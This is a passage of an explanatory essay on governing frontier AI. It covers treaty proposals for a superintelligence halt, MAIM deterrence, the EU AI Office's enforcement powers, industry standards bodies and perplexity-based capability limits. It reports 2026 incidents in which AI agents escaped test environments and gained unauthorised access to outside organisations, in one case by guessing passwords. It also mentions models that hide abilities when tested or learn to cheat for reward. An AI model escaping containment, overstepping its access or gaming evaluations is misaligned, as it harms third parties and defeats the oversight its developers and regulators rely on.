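A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the project electronically, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory. The other members promise not to retaliate. Members may also attack projects in countries outside the agreement, although those countries have made no such promise and may have nuclear weapons.

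The council reviews each attack afterwards. In the later paper, the council needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

A country may leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must first hand over or destroy its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty. A government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips first, so in practice the rule would mostly serve to establish when the other members may act.

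Other governments might have to act fast if one broke the treaty. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, but suppose it takes 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over 100,000 H100s could perform that many in 116 days, much less than the year that the Iran deal was meant to allow for a response. If algorithms had secretly kept improving threefold a year for four years, it would need less than a day and a half.

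Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place may make breakout too quick. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the AI services they already use. Under the later paper's proposal, the council could limit chip production instead. The paper also mentions stronger options, such as giving the United States and China switches to permanently disable each other's chips, or keeping important data centres in third countries. Some protection of this kind is probably necessary if the agreement is to last for decades.

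### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues concede the most obvious objection, that governments don't currently want this agreement, and they do so again in the 2026 version. MIRI replies that governments have often found the will to act suddenly, for example after a crisis. In the meantime, the United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals, set up hotlines, announce large training runs in advance and test inspection methods together. These steps are worth taking even if no ban follows. But chips will keep spreading and models will keep improving while diplomats work on them, so the full agreement may be much harder to verify by the time anyone is ready to sign it.

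Campaigners are trying to create that political will. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 plan for a single consortium, runs ControlAI, a British group that asks legislators for a ban. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three others, proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years. It would also ban some abilities that might lead to superintelligence, such as an AI system's ability to improve other AI systems at machine speed or to escape from the computers meant to contain it.

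A ban on abilities has the advantage that better algorithms don't weaken it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate abilities, but a developer may not discover what a model can do until after training, when somebody could already steal it. A treaty could use both Miotti's approach, which describes more accurately what people are afraid of, and a compute limit, which gives inspectors something they can measure before training.

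Supporters of a ban sometimes underestimate how serious an objection the lost benefits are. Existing models and specialised medical systems would remain, but people would have to wait for whatever a safe superintelligence could do. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss from going ahead is 800 million lives, or about 13 years of deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore accept a pause of up to that length if it removes the risk. At a 60% risk, the limit is 80 years. A 10% risk alone doesn't justify a halt of several decades unless one also counts future generations, which would justify a much longer wait, or doubts that the benefits would be so large.

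Ending the ban could also be very difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once researchers have spent years solving problems in making AI share human values, and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence. But they also expect the hardest of these problems to appear only in more capable systems, which the agreement prohibits. Researchers might therefore solve every problem they are allowed to study and still lack the evidence to lift the ban. Under the later paper's proposal, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the council could raise them, which makes the ban easier to end but also easier to weaken too soon.

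The ban also increases the temptation to cheat, because a secret project would have no competitors if everyone else had stopped. In the worked example, having no rival raises a careful project's expected payoff from 57 to 95. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would destroy the cheating government along with everyone else, but this deters only governments that believe it.

Other governments would have to fear getting caught, and their own staff may be the most likely to expose them. Both drafts offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families. If a secret project employs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. This is another reason to worry about anything that lets smaller teams do the same work.

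Critics fear that these powers would help authoritarian governments, just as a single shared project might. Scher and colleagues respond that an uncontrolled race could leave as few as one to ten people in charge of superintelligence.

### Threats instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can restrain each other without any agency. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They reason that a state that builds superintelligence will endanger every other state if it loses control of it, and will have the others at its mercy if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Once every government understands this, none should expect a bid for dominance to work.

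They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. States would begin by spying and could move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities, although Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

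In the worked example, sabotage has an advantage over a fine because it takes effect before the culprit has won. A developer that hurries alone expects 70. If its careful rival stops it and then finishes the job safely, it gets 95% of 20, or 19. Mutual care would give it 57, so hurrying is worse if the chance of sabotage is above about 25%. But rivals may also sabotage careful projects, because they fear dominance as well as accidents. Being careful gives a state little protection if others would attack it anyway.

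Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, nobody can verify it, and states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. The later MIRI drafts include both inspectors and force, so the last objection does not apply to them, but the doubts about verification and military demand still do.

One problem with MAIM is that nobody has agreed what would justify an attack. A nuclear missile launch is usually obvious, but a large training run might be a bid for dominance or work on an ordinary commercial product. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that conduct AI research entirely without people. Companies are likely to approach that point gradually, automating one task at a time, and rivals may disagree about when they have reached it. Hendrycks and colleagues list the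 choice of thresholds among the problems that need constant revision, and they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate. Nuclear deterrence has survived some vagueness about red lines, but nuclear powers seldom had to decide whether to attack a project that might be harmless. Under MAIM, they could face that decision every few months.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that sabotage could also start a war. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities, improving cyberweapons so that states need not use missiles, and agreeing not to fortify AI projects. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would remain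 vulnerable.

They apply this reasoning to laboratory security, recommending enough protection to keep models safe from well-financed terrorists but not enough to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. If foreign agents can sabotage a laboratory, they can also steal from it, and a government that expects to steal the winning model has less reason to stop its rival from building it.

Hendrycks and colleagues have more difficulty explaining how governments would detect hidden projects. They say that spying on AI companies is easy and that insiders can be recruited as informants. This is plausible for companies whose staff use ordinary phones and office software, but less plausible for a military project whose staff live on a guarded base. Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments could rely on finding secret data centres, and prefer to track chips from the factory. Hendrycks and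 colleagues also want governments to track chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and hostile small states, but the same records would make it harder for a great power to hide a project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a description of how states already stand towards each other, and so as a danger that existed before the paper. But it also recommends that states expand their ability to attack AI projects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliated lobbying group, describes the paper as "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*. A government that follows the paper's advice will look more threatening to its rivals, whatever it intends.

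The two plans overlap more than their supporters' criticisms suggest. The MIRI agreement ultimately relies on the same sabotage and air strikes, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be more open about their data centres. An agency would make mistaken attacks less likely. Suppose spies watch 50 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. They recognise it 90% of the time, but they also wrongly suspect 4% of the others. A suspected project then has only about a 31% chance of being the real bid. If inspectors could clear nine out of ten of the wrongly suspected projects without clearing the real one, that chance would rise to about 82%.

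## The European Union's AI Office: a regulator that can inspect and fine

The European Union's AI Office already has legal power over frontier developers, whereas the agency in MIRI's draft treaty is only a proposal. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models and fine the companies that make them. Any company that offers a model in the EU's 27 countries must follow the EU's rules, even if it is based elsewhere. In the United States, by contrast, companies submit models for government testing voluntarily.

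### Which models the rules cover

The office enforces the AI Act, a 2024 law that requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have to do much more if their models carry "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as chemical and biological attacks, hacking, and loss of control over the AI.

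A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Better algorithms make any fixed limit of this kind less effective, but the European Commission can change this one without a new law. It can also add a model below the limit to the group, and its guidance mentions the model's autonomy and use of tools as possible reasons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the extra duties. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it. They must protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

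These duties are vague, since nobody drafting a law in 2023 could have listed the right tests for a model of 2026. Independent experts consulted companies and campaigners and wrote a code of practice that supplies the detail. Developers can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they obey the law, or they can convince the Commission some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused when the code came out in July 2025.

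Under the code, each frontier developer writes a safety framework that defines the risks it will accept, and reports to the office on how well each new model meets it. This lets the people who know the model best propose the standard, but it also invites regulatory capture, because a developer can propose a standard it already meets.

### From a conversation to a ban

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice", and keeps its legal powers for cases where these fail. It can then demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

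The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces a regulation that took effect in August. The regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the machines that run it, and this access must be at least equal to what the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. This is sensible because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to answer them.

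If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers these restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but he points out in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using another.

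### What the largest fine would cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

The largest possible fine is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion. The largest fine the Commission could impose in 2027 would then be about $1.5 billion, close to the $1.6 billion in adjusted operating profit that Anthropic reported for the first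 half of 2026.

A fine imposed before the end of 2026 would be far smaller, because it would depend on revenue in 2025. Anthropic took in $1.2 billion in the first half of that year and about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, an estimate based on the twelvefold growth in its third-quarter revenue since then. The maximum fine would probably be under $200 million. Fines are generally weaker against companies that grow this fast, because if revenue rises tenfold in a year, 3% of last year's revenue is only 0.3% of this year's.

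The possible gain from being first is much larger than the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. Before the sale, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Investors were paying for everything they hoped the company would become, so the lower figure is a rough guide to what a lead is worth. In the worked example, a fine that is certain to be imposed must exceed 13% of the winner's prize to keep two careful developers from hurrying. If the prize is $1.5 trillion, that is $195 billion, or 130 times the maximum fine. Even if the maximum fine were certain to be imposed, it would deter a developer from hurrying only if the prize were below about $11.5 billion.

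Fines can still deter lesser offences. Filing an incident report or answering a question honestly takes a developer little effort, and the Commission can impose the same maximum fine for misleading answers as for breaking the safety rules. As in aviation and banking, losing access to the market would hurt a company more than a fine. If a quarter of Anthropic's $50 billion in annual revenue came from the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it $12.5 billion a year. Either penalty would still be far smaller than the value of superintelligence.

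The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react to a fine. When it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened to retaliate on trade. All the leading Western frontier developers are American, so a large fine on one of them could provoke trade retaliation that costs European exporters more than the fine costs the company.

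### The agents that got out of their tests

The office got its first serious case only a few weeks after gaining its new powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) left the environments where developers were testing them and broke into real organisations.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. By September it had counted four incidents. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), says the models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found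 no attempt at concealment in these cases. In mid-September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing passwords it believed the test allowed it to use.

An earlier warning came in May, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the programming language Ruby. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required. Zhang (2026), in a legal analysis for the Chinese site Huxiu, adds that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let the training continue.

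In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others concerned how developers secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, later said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

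OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any of the organisations were in the EU. On 9 October it called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, the 60 outside experts who advise it. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement.

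The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

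### Does the law cover a model in testing?

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's research exemption, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models that a developer has placed on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which makes it awkward to apply to something not yet on sale.

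The Commission says developers must manage systemic risks over a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The AI Act gives this reading some support because it expressly requires developers to assess risks that come from development, a duty that would mean little if it began only at release. The companies can reply that the duty covers only systems that meet the Act's definition of a model. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if a model that escaped from a test was already on sale than if it was unreleased.

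The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which could matter here. The Act defines these as temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation that are meant to gather data. An agent that leaves a simulation by accident ends up in real-world conditions, but nobody meant to test it there. The rule was written for experiments that a company chooses to run in public.

The timing could also complicate enforcement. The duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine a year later, and the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents both fell in between. The companies could argue that the Commission can't fine them for what happened before it had that power. That argument wouldn't cover their answers to the October questions, and the Commission may find it easier to punish a misleading answer than an escape.

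If the exemption covers a model that a developer keeps for its own research, the office could inspect the developer's older products but not the dangerous work it was doing internally. Some American states have tried to avoid this. Zhang notes that California counts the computation used for retraining, and that a law in Illinois applies to development as well as release, although most disclosure duties there still begin when a developer deploys the model. The EU could settle the question by amending the definition, which would take a new law.

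### Can a regulator know enough and act in time?

Critics of central regulation can draw on Friedrich Hayek's argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that no planner can collect it. In AI, the people who know how a frontier model fails are the engineers who watched it fail. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in September, and the office also has to oversee Anthropic's competitors.

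The office learns most of what it knows from the companies. When OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident, the system for reporting incidents failed at the first step. The office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can now demand access to models, but it can't demand access to a model it doesn't know exists.

The AI Office doesn't need to be able to build a model to inspect one. Hayek was writing about planners who decide what everyone should produce, whereas the office lets developers decide what to build and asks them for evidence that it is safe enough. The developers have to do most of the work, and the office has to find the flaws in it. Forty competent people with access to the weights could find many of them, especially with the panel's help.

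Inspection is difficult because there is no agreed way to tell whether a very capable model is safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all failed to predict what their own agents would do. This weakens the case for relying on the developers' judgement as much as the case for relying on the regulator's. People could reasonably conclude that everyone should stop developing such models, as MIRI does, or that society should prepare for surprises.

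The complaint about speed has better evidence. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those later, and the power to enforce them arrived more than five years after the proposal. The rules on high-risk uses of AI are delayed until December 2027. Individual cases can take even longer. The Commission opened its investigation into how Google ranked shopping results in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. A case against a frontier developer that took that long would outlast several generations of models.

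The office can move faster than that. It can issue an emergency order before finishing an investigation, and it can give a company as little as 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. But nearly five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the reports that proceedings might be close, even though the companies had already admitted the basic facts. Some of the delay is reasonable, since the office had only just received its powers and a court will eventually review how it used them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has enough legal power but needs political backing, money and expertise to use it immediately.

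Legal safeguards are slow for good reasons, since a regulator that could ban a product overnight on a hunch would also be dangerous. One remedy is to agree beforehand on how to respond to particular events. Pandit suggests that regulators could cut off a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem. If developers knew that a model would automatically lose access after escaping from a test, the office wouldn't need to win an argument about each case before acting.

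### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a broader objection than the regulator's pace. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI, like electricity or the internet, will take decades to change the world, because new methods must be turned into useful products and people and organisations must then change how they work. The two doubt that intelligence alone gives a system power over people, and they expect people to keep control with fairly ordinary methods, such as limiting what a system may access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down.

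They therefore oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning efforts to limit who may build or hold powerful models. They argue that it is hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and costs fall. It also leaves everyone dependent on a few suppliers, which gives those suppliers a great deal of power and means that one flaw or theft affects all of society. If a restricted model leaks anyway, people will face it without having practised defending against it.

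Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Since a criminal can get a model somewhere to write convincing fake emails, it makes more sense to improve email filters than to make every model refuse. The same reasoning supports fixing software flaws sooner and using AI to find them before attackers do. This approach resembles Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technology, and it doesn't require abolishing the AI Office. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to employ more technical experts and gather better evidence, which incident reports and whistleblower channels help provide. They mainly object to licences, bans and single projects.

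They also reject the idea that competition must reward carelessness, pointing to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have tended to fail. The worked example leaves out this sort of punishment by customers, which is the main reason companies are careful in many industries.

The events of the summer of 2026 give mixed evidence for their argument. The escapes look much like the accidents they would expect. At least some began with an ordinary mistake in setting up a test, and better containment would have prevented those. The victims recovered without needing a world authority to put things right. Zhang reports that Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of publicly seeking to hold it responsible.

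But the companies that suffered the break-ins had not agreed to take part in a test. An AI developer that breaks into another company may lose nothing, whereas a robotaxi company that injures someone loses its passengers' trust. Anthropic suffered no visible market penalty while it was disclosing its incidents between July and September, when its revenue exceeded that of the whole first half of the year. Customers may have admired its openness, or they may not have had time to leave.

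The speed of change is also hard to reconcile with decades of gradual adoption. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year before, and Amodei says models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that programmers are unusually quick to adopt software and can test what it produces, whereas hospitals have to be more careful. That is a fair reply about hospitals, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence because AI research is mostly programming, so the first organisations to be transformed could be the ones building the next model.

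Restriction and resilience can also support each other. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model whose abilities had alarmed officials, so that the agency could study it. Resilience depends on this kind of head start, which was possible because Anthropic hadn't let everyone download the model. Head starts shrink as others catch up, so a government gains little by restricting models if it then neglects its defences.

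How far society should rely on resilience depends on whether it can survive every accident. If each serious incident has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing irreparable damage, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of a hundred incidents will do so. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that ordinary defences keep the risk per incident far below one in a thousand, and they are probably right about the agents of 2026. MIRI's researchers would say that with a superintelligence the risk per incident is close to 100%. The AI Office can inspect today's models, but it can't measure this risk for a system that doesn't exist yet.

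## Oversight by the companies themselves: standards bodies and agreed limits

The AI Office gets most of its knowledge about frontier models from the companies that build them. Supporters of self-regulation conclude from this that the companies should write the safety rules and check each other. By the end of November 2026, the leading American developers had a plan for a standards body, a short accord with the president and a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. None of these had a stated penalty for a company that broke the rules.

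### A standards body without a government behind it

The plan for a standards body grew out of Demis Hassabis's July essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body does not appear to have opened by early December.

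Its planned duties are fairly modest. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. They expected to leave out Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models at first, but could include them once their models became capable enough.

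*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers at the industry's expense. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. Without that law, a broker who disliked a ruling could resign, and an AI developer probably could too under the current plan.

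OpenAI, Anthropic and Google originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create a joint public-private body, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, opposed new rules. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

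### What Washington requires

No federal agency has powers comparable to the AI Office's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that companies submit voluntarily. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Some people planning the industry body doubt that CAISI has the resources to test frontier models properly.

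In an executive order signed in June 2026, Trump told agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect computer systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order.

On 29 September, leaders of those three companies and of Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control: developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent directors make sure that managers fix any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"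 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Basu adds that, on the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, having staff who notice a danger is not enough. Independent directors might take such warnings more seriously, but investors who want the company to beat its competitors can pressure them too.

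In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The name is misleading because Trump had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. His statements on regulation have varied. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

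Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely. A bill would still need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

California already makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined for not following it. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of Anthropic's revenue if that reaches $50 billion in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance around the world.

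### A limit based on predicting text

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a violator.

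OpenAI reportedly put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test. This is some evidence that a developer will hold back without an authority forcing it to. But a company gives up much less by pausing alone to deal with an alarming fault than by holding back for years while rivals carry on.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model first learns to predict text, one piece at a time, in a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

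*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)*

Suppose a model gave the three words of the text "the cat slept" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, called the loss, is 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

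A big advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that better pretraining algorithms don't weaken it, because the improvement shows up in perplexity however little compute a developer uses. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop before they exceed the limit.

Perplexity is harder to compare between companies, because they divide text into different pieces. The model in the example gave the whole text a probability of 1/64. If another model gave it the same probability but divided the text into six pieces instead of three, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although its prediction was no better. Averaging over characters instead of pieces would remove this difference, but companies also use different test texts and software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the measure is still useful for following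 one company's progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed cooperation, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models:

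| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable of the two.

Kaplan also objects that a company could manipulate a model's score by changing how it trains or tests the model. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but under this limit they would want a worse score, and it is easy to make a model predict text badly. Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model rewarded only for results may learn to cheat.

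Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a model may hide its abilities if it recognises a test. Publishing the figures could also encourage recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, developers who knew their rivals' position often took greater risks. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's scores show competitors where it stands.

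### When a pause becomes a cartel

Even if the companies agreed on a measure, American competition law might stop them from agreeing on a limit. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output. Companies can face large fines, executives can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. An agreement by the leading AI developers to hold back better models could look like a restriction on output.

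AI companies that agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies defending an agreed AI slowdown on safety grounds would be making almost exactly that argument.

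The courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between companies to control the pace of a technology. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. Such agreements can delay safety improvements as well as dangerous products, and outsiders may not be able to tell which the companies intend.

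The president's approval of an accord wouldn't necessarily protect its signatories from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval was no defense for oil companies that had schemed to raise prices. Companies can usually write ordinary safety standards together, because courts weigh the standards' benefits against any harm to competition. The planned body's work on accident reports and auditors is therefore fairly safe legally, but an agreement to stop training is much riskier.

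Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones developers could adopt individually. That is legally safer, since each company may set its own pace. But in the 70% version of the worked example, each developer gains by dropping its own limit, so non-binding limits will not stop the race.

Congress could solve the legal problem by exempting agreements that a public agency supervises. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the government protect some voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Companies that want to pause together therefore probably need the government's help, even if they intend to do all the policing themselves.

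### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

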